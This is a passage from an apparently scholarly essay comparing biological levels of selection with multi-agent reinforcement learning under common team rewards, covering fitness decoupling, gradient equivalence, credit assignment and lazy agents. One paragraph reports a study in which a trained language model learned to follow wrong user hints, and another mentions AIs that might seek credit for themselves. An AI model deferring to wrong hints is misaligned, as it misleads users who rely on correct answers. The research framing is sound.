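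In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tested whether the cheats could serve as a mat's germ line. They started each mat from a single glue-making type. After six days, the mat had to be intact and contain some cheats. The researchers transferred only the cheats to fresh broth, where they had to produce glue-makers again within three days. One colony of the most common glue-making type then founded the next mat.

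In a preliminary run, all 120 lines of mats died out by the sixth generation. For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population. About five of the eight lines in each population needed replacing each generation, so selection among lines was strong. A control experiment differed only in that glue-makers, rather than cheats, carried each line forward.

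After ten generations, Hammerschmidt and colleagues compared evolved lines with ancestral ones. They measured a line's fitness by how many offspring mats it left in competition with a marked strain, and cell fitness by the number of cells in a mat at the end of the six-day phase. Each P value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if evolution had changed nothing.

| Cells that carried the line forward | Fitness of lines | Fitness of cells |
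| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheats | Rose (P = 0.039) | Fell (P = 0.0027) |
| Glue-makers (control) | Rose (P < 0.0001) | Rose (P = 0.036) |

In the control, better cells fully explain why the lines improved. In the main experiment, the lines improved although their mats held fewer cells, and they switched faster and more reliably between the two cell types. In the fittest line, a mutation in the gene *mutS* made part of another gene prone to gaining or losing one letter of DNA, and these changes turned glue production off or on. This switch arose in one lineage and spread to all eight lines of its population.

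Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of lines had become decoupled from that of cells, as the theory of transitions predicts. Selection acts on cells over hours and on lines over a nine-day cycle, and they think selection on lines had begun to outweigh selection on cells.

### Counting cells and groups over the same events

Three of the four researchers who ran the experiment later joined Bourrat in reinterpreting it. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, point out that a line's fitness covers a whole cycle, including the founding of new mats, but the cell count stops at day six. If a mat full of cells contains no cheats, all those cells die without descendants.

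They prove that cells and groups grow at the same rate in the long run if we count both over the same events, assuming only that the mix of group sizes settles down. Once the mix is stable, the average number of cells per group is fixed, so if the number of groups doubles, the number of cells must double too. An exception would require groups that can keep growing or shrinking without limit, which they consider unrealistic for these transitions.

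A small example shows how the appearance of decoupling arises. Suppose a colony is either a single cell or a pair. In each step, a quarter of the single cells die, a quarter stay single and half divide to become pairs. One new single cell is also released for every four present at the start of the step. Each pair releases six single cells and dies. If we start with 400 single cells and 100 pairs, we have 800 single cells and 200 pairs after one step. Colonies double from 500 to 1,000, and cells double from 600 to 1,200.

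Now suppose a mutation stops single cells from releasing offspring but lets each pair release nine cells instead of six. The table shows how much the numbers multiply per step under the different ways of counting that Bourrat and colleagues describe. (They use the logarithms of these factors.)

| What we count | Before the mutation | After the mutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cells inside one young colony, ignoring the births and deaths of colonies | 1.5 | 1.5 |
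| Cells that cannot form pairs | 1 | 0.75 |
| All cells, over all events | 2 | 2.25 |
| Colonies | 2 | 2.25 |

Someone who compared colonies with cells that can't form pairs would report that group fitness had risen while cell fitness had fallen, although over all events the mutation helped both equally. The cell count in the bacterial experiment resembles the first row because it leaves out what happens between colonies. Shelton and Michod's counterfactual fitness corresponds to the second row.

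Bourrat made a similar argument in 2015 against Okasha's claim that selection on groups becomes a separate process. Okasha used the example of sexual reproduction. Asexual organisms have more offspring per generation because they don't produce males, but sexual species cope better when conditions change, so selection seems to favor asexual reproduction among organisms and sexual reproduction among species. Bourrat replies that this compares organisms over one generation with species over millions of years. Over one generation, asexual organisms and asexual species would both do better, and over millions of years both would do worse. He thinks it is still useful to describe selection at two levels, because in practice nobody can follow every organism for so long, but that this is not evidence of two processes.

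The same mistake is easy to make with robots. If robot A stops to clear B's aisle, it delivers less over the next ten minutes, but the team delivers more over the hour. An engineer who compared A's ten-minute count with the team's hourly total might conclude that A had given something up for the team. But under a common reward, A's reward over the hour rises by exactly as much as the team's.

### What a low solo fitness can show

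Bourrat and colleagues prefer to describe transitions by traits and the trade-offs between them. Most of the evolved bacterial lines seem to have gained persistence but lost cells. Two lines gained persistence without losing cells, and Bourrat and colleagues suggest that breaking a trade-off in this way is a useful marker of a transition.

Their clearest example is cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise and in some cases also capture nitrogen from the air. Photosynthesis gives off oxygen, which disables the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so some single-celled species photosynthesise by day and capture nitrogen by night. *Anabaena* grows as a chain in which some cells specialise in capturing nitrogen, which they exchange for carbon products from their neighbours, so the chain can do both jobs well at once.

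eLife published the referees' reports with the paper, and they include a strong defence of Michod. The evolutionary biologist Matthew Herron complained that the paper attacked a version of the model that Michod and his colleagues had explicitly rejected, since they meant counterfactual fitness, or how well a cell would do alone. The editor, Will Ratcliff, added an example from snowflake yeast, whose cells stay attached after dividing. Over generations the cells became longer, which made the clusters larger but slowed the cells' growth. A cell with this shape would do worse alone, so we can infer that selection among clusters produced it. Another referee, Corina Tarnita, had always found fitness decoupling contrived, but the editor and all three referees eventually agreed that both approaches have merit.

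Bourrat and colleagues answered that they objected only to the idea of a transfer, not to counterfactual fitness. A hypothetical quantity can't be transferred. Fitness also isn't conserved, as energy is, so a loss by the cells needn't equal the group's gain. Michod's numbers illustrate this. When the two generalists become specialists, the cells' fitness falls by 0.32 in total and the group's rises by 0.36. If the generalists had been at (0.3, 0.3), the cells would have lost 0.18 and the group would have gained 0.64. Bourrat and colleagues also quote Michod's warning that talk of "transfer" may wrongly suggest a conserved quantity.

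They add that solo fitness does not help cause the change. If long cells had also been better for a yeast living alone, selection in the clusters would still have made the cells longer. Herron disagreed that this makes solo fitness uninformative, and he is right that it can still be good evidence. Shelton and Michod give a precise way to use it as evidence. They split the change in a trait that selection produces (the covariance term of the Price equation) into the change that would have happened if every cell lived alone and the remainder, which they attribute to the group.

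Suppose half the yeast cells are round and half are long. In clusters, round cells have a fitness of 1 and long cells 1.5, so the share of long cells rises from 50% to 60%. Alone, round cells would still have a fitness of 1, but long cells only 0.8. Solo fitness contributes −4 percentage points to the change, and the effect of living in groups contributes +14. If living in groups made no difference to fitness, its contribution would be zero. A herd of fast deer would then count as a case of individual selection, as Williams thought it should.

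The method assumes that only selection on groups can make cells worse at living alone, leaving aside chance and genetic linkage between traits. It also needs a measurement of solo fitness, and the bacterial experiment provides only a rough one. Hammerschmidt and colleagues grew cheats in shaken wells, where mats can't form, and found no significant difference in growth rate between evolved and ancestral lines (P = 0.13). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that counterfactual fitness fell, though it was the best-known evidence for decoupling.

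### Members of a trained team

To compare robots with cells, suppose a pair's deliveries per hour equal ten times its total effort at clearing aisles multiplied by its total effort at carrying parcels, which has the same form as Michod's model. The first two pairs below use the numbers from his model, and in the last pair B has become a lazy agent.

| Pair | Common reward, paid to each robot | A's score alone | B's score alone |
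| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both robots do some of each job | 6.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A only clears, B only carries | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A does some of each job, B does nothing | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

Under the common reward, the specialists receive 10 each, not zero. The members' rewards can't differ from the team's because the engineers define them to be equal, so no theorem about stable populations is needed. Saying that the reward belongs to the team and that the members have none is only a way of bookkeeping, and taking it literally would stop the training. If the team were credited with 10 and each robot received 0, every REINFORCE update would be zero and neither robot would learn anything. A common reward therefore gives each separately trained member a stake in the result, equal to everybody else's.

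The loss of independence is the part of the export view that carries over. A clearer and a carrier do better together than two generalists, and each is useless alone. Unlike individual rewards, a common reward doesn't discourage A from specializing in clearing. But it doesn't make the robots specialize, and two generalists trained on it may each still score well alone. By Michod's standard, such a team has no conflict but still isn't a new individual. Training also never uses the solo scores, so a fall in them can't cause the team to improve. Bourrat and colleagues make the same point about cells.

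B scores 0 alone both as a dedicated carrier and as an idle robot, so we have to compare how the team does without it in each case. Without the carrier, deliveries fall from 10 to 0, and without the idle robot they stay at 1.6. Even real dependence may not make a team an individual. Bourrat and colleagues note that the solo fitness of organisms that live among helpful neighbours can also fall without a higher-level individual forming.

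Cells also lose their independence more permanently than robots do. In a model by Eric Libby and colleagues, which Bourrat and colleagues discuss, groups accumulate mutations that help in a group but harm a cell living alone, which makes a return to solitary life harder even when conditions favour it. A robot with frozen weights is stuck in a similar way, but its engineers can start training again. If they put A alone in a warehouse and rewarded its own deliveries, A would have its own score from the first hour, and it could learn to carry as soon as it happened to try. The engineers therefore determine whether A has a separate stake by choosing what to reward.

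The cells of a body never entirely lose their separate fitness. Bourrat and colleagues recommend counting cells within a single body when asking which mutant line might take over, as in cancer. Such a line grows for a while, harming the body. Members who share a common team reward have no separate scores to compare in this way, so on this point the reward aligns them more completely than a body aligns its cells. Engineers bring separate scores back when they train on estimates of each member's contribution.

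Okasha's other sense of group fitness, the number of offspring groups, rarely applies because most training does not copy teams. Without offspring teams, there is no counterpart to the final stage of Okasha's account, in which a group's success is no longer proportional to that of its members.

A member's dependence on its teammates does not show what that member pursues. Suppose the engineers remove B and stop all training, so that A can learn nothing new from reward. If A keeps clearing aisles that nobody uses, it had learned only its part of the job, and deliveries were at most the pair's goal. If A starts carrying parcels itself, it was already pursuing deliveries, even though its reward had never distinguished its own success from the team's.

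## Whether many learners on one reward amount to one learner

Two robots with separate networks look like two learners, because each adjusts its own weights after every reward. We could also describe them as one learner whose weights are stored in two machines. For the simplest training method, both descriptions predict exactly the same weight changes. The robots can still settle on a poor joint plan, but so can a single learner that has to choose each robot's actions independently.

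### One update in separate blocks

Take a task that lasts one step. The team's expected reward J is the sum, over all joint actions a, of the reward R(a) times the probability π(a|h). Its gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises J fastest, is

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a|h) = E[R ∇log π(a|h)]

where the second form follows from ∇π = π∇log π. The vector ∇log π(a|h), which statisticians call the score, is the direction that makes joint action a more probable. REINFORCE follows the gradient by sampling. The team tries a joint action, receives R, and moves the weights by αR times the score.

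If the members act independently given what they observe, the joint probability is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(a|h) = log π₁(a₁|h₁) + … + log πₙ(aₙ|hₙ)

Let θᵢ be member i's weights. They appear in only one of these terms, so

∇ log π(a|h) with respect to θᵢ = ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ|hᵢ)

The left side is what a single learner controlling everyone's weights would calculate for the block θᵢ. The right side is what member i calculates from its own observations and action, without needing to know what the other robot did. Both are multiplied by the same R, so the updates are identical. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) proves this for tasks with many steps and for members with limited memory.

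The theorem requires the members to learn simultaneously, since freezing B while A learns would remove B's block from the update. It also requires the single learner in the comparison to choose each robot's action separately, using only what that robot observed. Peshkin and colleagues call such a policy a factored controller, whereas a joint controller can give the joint actions any probabilities.

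So robots trained with REINFORCE on a common team reward together carry out a single optimization of one quantity, however many machines are involved. This weakens the case for treating the members as separate optimizers during training, but the goals they learn can still differ.

### The gradient as a covariance

The probabilities of all joint actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the average score is zero. An average of products is a covariance when one of the factors averages zero, which gives

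∇J = Cov(R, ∇log π)

The selection term of the Price equation is Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness with a trait. Here the reward replaces fitness and the score replaces the trait.

We can make the connection exact by treating the team's possible joint actions as a population. A small change δ in the weights multiplies the probability of joint action a by about 1 + δ·∇log π(a|h), and this factor is the action's fitness w. If the change is a gradient step, δ = α∇J, then by the Price equation the expected reward rises by about α times the squared length of ∇J, which can't be negative. Similarly, in Gardner's result for groups without internal competition, the gain equals a variance, which also can't be negative.

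Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning in this way and test it on language models. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints from a user, rewarding it only for correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The covariance between the probability ratio and hint-following closely predicted the change. Training can therefore spread a behaviour that isn't directly rewarded, if it tends to accompany success.

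Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms from one formula, which he describes as a way of dividing change into parts rather than an empirical hypothesis. Since the formula fits nearly everything that learns, fitting it doesn't alone make a team resemble an organism.

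The make-up of the population matters more. With a factored policy, the probability ratio for a joint action is the product of the members' ratios:

w(a₁, a₂) = w₁(a₁) × w₂(a₂)

If training makes robots A and B each 10% more likely to go north, both going north becomes 21% more likely. The reward goes to joint actions, but training can make a joint action more likely only by making at least one robot more likely to do its part. The engineer who copied successful robots individually and shuffled them into new teams had the same difficulty.

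### Training two robots on Hi-Lo

The game with two docks shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that A goes north and q the probability that B does. The team's expected number of crates is

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and its slope in p is 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1. The slope in q is 3p − 1. A becomes more likely to go north only while B does so more than a third of the time.

Suppose both robots start with a 0.2 probability of going north. Both slopes are −0.4, so both robots become less likely to go north, which makes the slopes steeper. The table shows how their probabilities change with steps of 0.1 times the slope. It also shows a joint learner, which has one probability for each of the four joint actions and starts from the same behaviour with the same step size. At each step, the joint learner shifts probability towards the joint actions with above-average reward, keeping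 the total at 1.

| Step | Separate robots: chance that each goes north | Separate robots: expected crates | Joint learner: chance that both go north | Joint learner: expected crates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.165 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

The separate robots improve at every step and end up always going south. The joint learner sends both robots north every time from step 16 on.

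A single learner that controls both p and q but draws the two actions independently has the gradient (3q − 1, 3p − 1). This is exactly what the two robots calculated between them, so the learner follows the left half of the table. Changing both probabilities at once doesn't help, because raising both from 0 to ε makes the expected number of crates 1 − 2ε + 3ε², which is below 1 until ε reaches 2/3. Small steps can't cross a dip that wide. The joint learner faces no dip, because it can move probability straight from "both south" to "both north", gaining one crate for each unit of probability moved.

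The restricted policy therefore causes the failure, not the number of optimizers. The failure also depends on where training starts. With small steps, the sum p + q changes at a rate of 3(p + q) − 2, so the robots end up in the north whenever the sum starts above 2/3. If both starting probabilities were drawn at random, about 22% of pairs would end up in the south.

### How general the trap is

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework*, prove that some tasks have a whole region of starting weights from which this kind of training ends at a worse policy. In their example, two players each pick one of three options. They earn 10, 5 or 1 for matching, depending on the option, and lose 30 for any mismatch. If both players favor the option worth 5 but each picks the best option 1% of the time, they mismatch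 about 2% of the time, and their average reward falls from 5 to about 4.31. Ye and colleagues note that the trap arises because the policies are separate, however they are represented. They point out that gradient training with a standard (softmax) representation does reach the best policy for a single agent choosing among all the options.

Their remedy is to have the members choose in a fixed order during training, with each seeing the choices made before its own. This turns the team's problem into a single agent's problem with more steps, so any guarantee for single agents carries over. The engineers then train separate policies to imitate the result. If every member can observe the whole situation, the separate policies perform just as well.

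*Both robots always go north* is thus a factored policy. Two separate robots can carry it out without communicating, though they may never find it if they are trained from a bad start. They cannot carry out some other policies this way, however they are trained. Peshkin and colleagues describe a diet of vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If one controller picks the drink and another the food, each at random with the right frequencies, 18% of meals combine them wrongly.

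Experiments with larger algorithms give similar results. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) describes a matrix game with two equally good joint actions. MAPPO, a widely used method that trains separate policies with a shared critic, settled on a worse joint action in every run. When the second member's choice could depend on the first's during training, the team reached the best result every time, even with the independent policies produced at the end.

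Learners can escape some poor equilibria, though. Peshkin and colleagues prove that gradient training can stop at every strict Nash equilibrium, where a change by any one member alone would lower the reward. In one of their games, a safe choice gave a reward of 5, and a risky choice gave 10 if the players coordinated. The safe equilibrium wasn't strict, because the second player's behaviour made no difference there. Learners typically moved towards it at first, but they ended with a reward close to 10 in all ten runs.

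A restricted policy can even help. Peshkin and colleagues also trained two simulated footballers that saw only the squares around them, and compared them with a central learner that received both players' observations. The separate learners did considerably better than the central learner, which sometimes found a good strategy and sometimes a bad one. But the central learner used a different method, Q-learning, which handles partial information badly, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of separating the learners.

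### Learners that estimate values

Q-learning is also where the mathematical equivalence breaks down. It stores an estimate Q(a) of how much reward each action brings, and after receiving a reward r it updates that estimate by a fraction λ of the error:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs of learners that mostly take the action with the highest estimated reward. An independent learner keeps estimates only for its own actions. A joint-action learner keeps an estimate for every combination of its own and its partner's actions, and counts how often the partner has chosen each action.

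Their best-known test is the climbing game. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives its common payoffs as follows:

| | B's action 1 | B's action 2 | B's action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A's action 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A's action 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

While B is still choosing at random, A's three actions give average rewards of −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so A moves to action 3. B moves to action 3 for the same reason, and they get 5. B then finds that action 2 gives 6 against A's action 3, and switches. A finds that action 2 gives 7 against B's action 2, and switches too. They stay there because A would get only 6 or −30 by switching alone, and B only 0 or −30.

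Joint-action learners did little better than independent ones. Each has an estimate close to 11 for the best combination, but it chooses only its own action and values that action based on what its partner will probably do. A single controller with the same nine estimates would choose the combination worth 11. So giving every member full information about the team's payoffs doesn't turn the members into one learner if each still takes its partner's behaviour as given.

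Some of their learners used a more optimistic rule, which values each action by the best result possible if the partner matched it. This is the first-mover rationality that Jørgensen and colleagues describe, and it has the same weakness. In a second game, two combinations tied for best, and the learners were penalized if each chose an action from a different one. Purely optimistic learners did badly in this game. Learners that weighted their optimism by how likely the partner was to match reached one of the best combinations every time.

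Optimism also helps policy gradient methods. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), optimistic learners earned 275 over 25 rounds of the climbing game, or 11 per round, while the other methods earned at most 175, or 7 per round. Optimistic updates depart from the true gradient, which lets separate learners reach the result a joint learner would find.

Large update steps can also make the learners depart from the gradient. *ACPO* (2026) describes a game in which both players start at action A and earn 0. The team would earn more if either player switched to B alone, but the result is catastrophic if both switch. Each player's own update favours B, so if they update at the same time, both may switch. If they take turns, the first switches and the second then has no reason to. A single learner with a factored policy would make the same mistake if it took an equally large step in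 both blocks, so the number of learners isn't the cause here either.

### Noise from teammates

The gradient identity holds for every update, but each update is a noisy estimate. Suppose the team's reward is the sum of n independent contributions with equal variance σ². A member's contribution has covariance σ² with the total, whose standard deviation is σ√n, so the correlation between them is

σ² / (σ × σ√n) = 1/√n

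| Members | Correlation of one member's contribution with the team reward | Rounds needed to notice it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 8 |
| 10 | 0.32 | about 40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 400 |

The last column uses the rule of thumb that a correlation measured over N rounds fluctuates by about 1/√N, so it takes roughly 4n rounds for the signal to be twice as large as the fluctuation. With fewer rounds, B's idling may coincide by chance with A's best work, and training will then strengthen idling, which is one way a lazy agent can arise.

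Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the corresponding formula for the variance of a member's gradient estimate:

variance ≈ σ²(own exploration) + (n − 1) × σ²(teammates)

Engineers have to collect data in proportion to the size of the team to keep the error constant. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, likewise prove that estimates based on everybody's actions have more variance than estimates based on a member's own, and that the excess grows linearly with the number of members. The problem is worse in some tasks. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) shows that in a simple game with two options per member, the chance of a gradient step in the right direction falls exponentially as members join. This is because, if a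 reward arrives only when everybody picks the right option, ten robots choosing at random succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts.

Radke and colleagues argue that a member can learn only if its actions give it enough information about the reward, and if some actions give it more than others. Spreading rewards over a larger team can destroy both conditions, which they say is why small teams sometimes outperform large ones.

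A single learner with a factored policy and the same reward would calculate the same updates, including this noise, so the noise doesn't show that there are separate learners confusing one another. Any network trained on a single reward has to work out how much each of its weights contributed. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) notes that under a common reward, single-agent methods apply if the members function as one decision-maker, but the reward alone doesn't show whose action earned it. A central learner has an advantage only if it uses its view of everyone's actions to assign credit.

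### Credit for individual members

The oldest such method is the difference reward. It subtracts from the team's reward what the team would have earned if member i had done something else:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a with member i's action replaced by a default)

In the warehouse with the fallen box, the team delivers 10 parcels if A clears B's aisle and 8 if A doesn't. With "work your own aisle" as the default, A's difference reward for clearing is 10 − 8 = 2. When the team reward is a sum of independent contributions, subtracting the reward under the default removes the teammates' part, and the correlation between an agent's reward and its own contribution rises from 1/√n to 1.

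Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened if a member had acted differently. Yang and Liu point out that this takes access to the reward function or a simulator. Other methods learn a substitute. COMA trains a central critic to estimate how the team would have done with a different action from one member. Value decomposition splits the team's estimated value into a part for each member, for example as a sum. It fails on tasks that don't have that form, such as Hi-Lo, where no two sets of individual scores add up to payoffs of 2, 0, 0 and 1.

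Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change the training objective as long as b depends only on the teammates' actions. The baseline changes the update by b times member i's score, which averages zero whatever the teammates do. Because b is constant while the teammates' actions stay fixed, the corrected signal ranks member i's actions exactly as the team reward does. This type of credit assignment therefore reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. Two robots starting at 0.2 on Hi-Lo would still drift to the south dock, but more smoothly.

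Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, extend this to teams whose members act in a fixed order and see what came before, as in a chain of language models. Member k's credit is the change in the team's expected reward when it acts:

credit of k = E[R | actions up to and including k] − E[R | actions before k]

Suppose a planner, a coder and a reviewer write a program, and their reward is the share of tests it passes. The average share for such a team is 0.5. After an unusually good plan the expected share rises to 0.7, after a poor attempt at the code it falls to 0.4, and after a thorough review it rises to 0.9. If each member is credited with the change in the expected share, the planner gets +0.2, the coder −0.3 and the reviewer +0.5. These credits add up to 0.4, the amount by which the result exceeded the original expectation. A common reward would have given all three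 0.9, reinforcing the coder's mistake along with the reviewer's correction.

To estimate these credits without extra tests, COSAC fits a simple model of how the reward depends on the members' actions, then samples how later members would have continued. In artificial games with 16 members, its error in estimating credit was a thirtieth of the error of MA-GRPO, which gives every member the common reward. Learning improved less. With ten members, average regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) was 0.102 for COSAC and 0.125 for MA-GRPO, and with two members MA-GRPO did slightly better. In a coding test with four language models, COSAC cut the shortfall during training by 61%, but one of the ten tasks accounted for most of the difference, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs.

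### Whether credit gives members stakes of their own

These methods give members different numbers, as individual rewards do. But an individual reward can set a robot against its team, as when A lost a parcel by clearing B's aisle. An accurate credit can't, because it ranks a member's options in the same order as the team's expected reward does.

A member also cannot build up credit the way a cancerous cell line builds up descendants. In COSAC's formula, the second term is the average of the first over everything member k might have done, so the member's average credit is zero whether it is skilful or useless. If the reviewer improves so much that the team always passes every test, the reviewer's credit for a typical review falls back to zero while the team's reward stays at 1. Credit measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected, so it is a poor candidate for something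 a member could have more of at its teammates' expense.

Separate interests could still enter in two ways. A member might learn to want the credit for itself, as Redwood Research's analysis of fitness-seeking AIs allows, although the formula doesn't reward that motive on average. The estimates of credit can also be wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a two-member game where the reward depends only on whether the two choices are both odd or both even, so no sum of separate contributions can represent it. An additive model gave a regret of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 from the plain common reward. Adding terms for pairs of actions lowered it to 0.084. A member that follows mistaken credit learns something the team reward never favoured, but the mistake doesn't serve the member either.

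### One network for every member

When all members run the same network, θ appears in every term of log π(a|h), and the joint update is the sum of the updates the members would make separately. In Hi-Lo, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the shared probability p is 2(3p − 1), which is −0.8 at p = 0.2, so p also falls for the copies, twice as fast as for separate learners.

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study what such training can and can't find in games with a common payoff, where the members are interchangeable and follow the same strategy. They prove that if no small change to the shared strategy raises the payoff, then no member can raise it by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

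To prove this, suppose one member could gain by switching to some action. Let every member switch to it with a tiny probability ε. The chance that exactly one switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to ε² and so negligible. The single switches help, so the shared strategy couldn't have been a local optimum.

In one example, two self-driving taxis can serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same group. If both taxis use the same strategy and nothing tells them apart, they do best by each tossing a coin to choose a group, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi keeps tossing its coin, the team still averages 1.5 whatever the other does. An engineer who retrained only one taxi would therefore see no improvement and might conclude that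 the team was as good as it could be, although changing both so that they served different groups would earn 2.

Separate weights remove this obstacle. Suppose one taxi becomes slightly more likely to drive home. The other then does better by driving to work, which gives the first a stronger reason to drive home, and their strategies move apart until the taxis earn 2. Emmons and colleagues show that, leaving aside games with certain ties, a shared strategy is stable against small changes by several members at once if and only if it involves no randomness. In their simulations of randomly generated games, the best shared strategy was unstable in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the number of players and actions.

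Copies needn't behave alike, however, if they observe different things. If each taxi could read its own number plate, one shared network could learn that odd plates go home and even plates go to work, and the copies would earn 2. Sharing weights lowers the team's reward only to the extent that differences in what its members observe can't make up for it. Sometimes it lowers the reward only slightly even without such differences. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that earn 1 if they all choose one action, and slightly more if exactly one robot takes a second action while the rest take a third. Identical robots aiming for the better outcome would achieve it at most 39% of the time, so their best shared strategy is for all of them to choose the first action, and this strategy is stable.

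A team with a shared network is the counterpart of biology's clonal groups, but the taxis show that even here "one learner" can mean different things. The training algorithm has one set of weights and one objective, yet it can't send one taxi home and the other to work, as a single dispatcher could. Emmons and colleagues mention an older equivalence from game theory that fits this case. A team of players with the same strategy is mathematically the same as one player with imperfect recall, who makes several choices without remembering the others. The mathematics of training therefore permits describing the team as many members or as one forgetful agent. To act like a dispatcher with a working memory, the team would need something that the reward doesn't supply, such as a channel between the taxis.

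## Hens, robots and game players scored as groups

Breeders, roboticists and machine-learning researchers have scored individuals by how their group did, and their experiments can help show whether these individuals keep objectives of their own. Because fixed habits can also earn a high group score, the most informative experiments changed the group's circumstances or its members.

### Breeding by the cage

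Hens that share a crowded cage peck one another, sometimes to death. If a breeder keeps the hens that lay the most eggs, some of them may owe their success to bullying. The geneticist William Muir instead filled each cage with daughters of one rooster and kept or rejected each family as a unit, as he describes in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). Yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Yearly egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the average hen survived for 348 days instead of 169.

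People who locate the goal in the group can point out that Muir never selected a hen for her own egg production, so calmer behaviour spread because calmer cages did better. But the hens in a cage were sisters or half-sisters, and a hen that spares her sisters protects copies of her own genes, so inclusive fitness theory predicts calmer hens too. A calm hen also needn't pursue the cage's output, which rises simply because she pecks less. The experiment is good evidence that a group's score can shape its members' behaviour, but it did not test whether the cage or the hen would find another way to keep production up if conditions changed.

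In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009), Markus Waibel, Laurent Keller and Dario Floreano evolved simulated foraging robots in teams whose members had either identical or different control programs. For each kind of team, they tried selecting the best individual robots and selecting the best teams. No combination was best for every task. When cooperating put the robot that did it at a disadvantage, teams of identical robots did best.

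This fits the theory of clonal groups, which leave selection no differences within a team to act on.

### The lazy agent

Experiments with learning agents had a different problem. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of players on one team reward in small mazes. In a task called Fetch, the team earns 3 points when a player picks up an object and 5 when a player brings it back. The players do best by taking turns, with one collecting while the other returns an object. But training could produce one busy player and one that contributed almost nothing, which Sunehag and colleagues called a lazy agent.

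Laziness can develop when one player learns faster than the other. Suppose A earns 8 points per trip through a narrow corridor, and B's clumsy attempts block a quarter of A's trips. The team then loses an average of 2 points per trip, so B learns to keep still unless it earns more than that itself. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a football team rewarded for goals. When the weaker player shoots, the result is worse on average, so that player learns not to shoot.

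Laziness alone is weak evidence that members keep their own objectives, even though a lazy agent resembles a worker who lives off colleagues. A gains whatever B gains by standing still, and while B is clumsy, its idleness raises the team's score. Sunehag and colleagues also found laziness when a single central learner controlled both players, so there was no second learner to have a separate interest. A better explanation is a trap like the south dock, where the team would do better if B became skilled but does worse while B is learning.

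On a Fetch map with one corridor, players with separate weights also became lazy, even when the algorithm learned to split the team's estimated value between them. Players that shared weights and were told their roles learned the task perfectly.

In a game of Fetch, the part of the value estimate that the algorithm assigned to each player rose shortly before that player's own pick-ups and deliveries, although the environment had rewarded the whole team for all of them. Those who locate the goal in the members could say that each member had developed its own measure of success from the common reward. However, training fitted only the sum of the two parts to the team's reward. Each player helped to maximize that sum by choosing the action with the highest value on its own part, so the two measures did not compete.

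Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, studied laziness among learners with separate networks. In one of their tasks, four hunters chase two prey, and each catch takes at least two hunters. All four hunters then get 5 points each, even if two of them stayed idle. Pina and colleagues conclude that a team can solve a task without every member learning to cooperate.

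Their remedy credits a hunter with a capture only if that hunter could see a prey just beforehand. This improved both the team's results and the skills of individual members. The rule is rough, since it rewards a hunter that merely watched and gives nothing to one that drove the prey towards the others and then lost sight of it. It also replaces the common reward with individual ones, so the improvement doesn't show what the members were pursuing under the common reward.

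### Evolving the members' own rewards

Rewards other than a common one can also make members serve a team. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play capture the flag. Two teams try to steal each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents rewarded only for the result of the game learned nothing, because one signal at the end gives too little information about thousands of actions.

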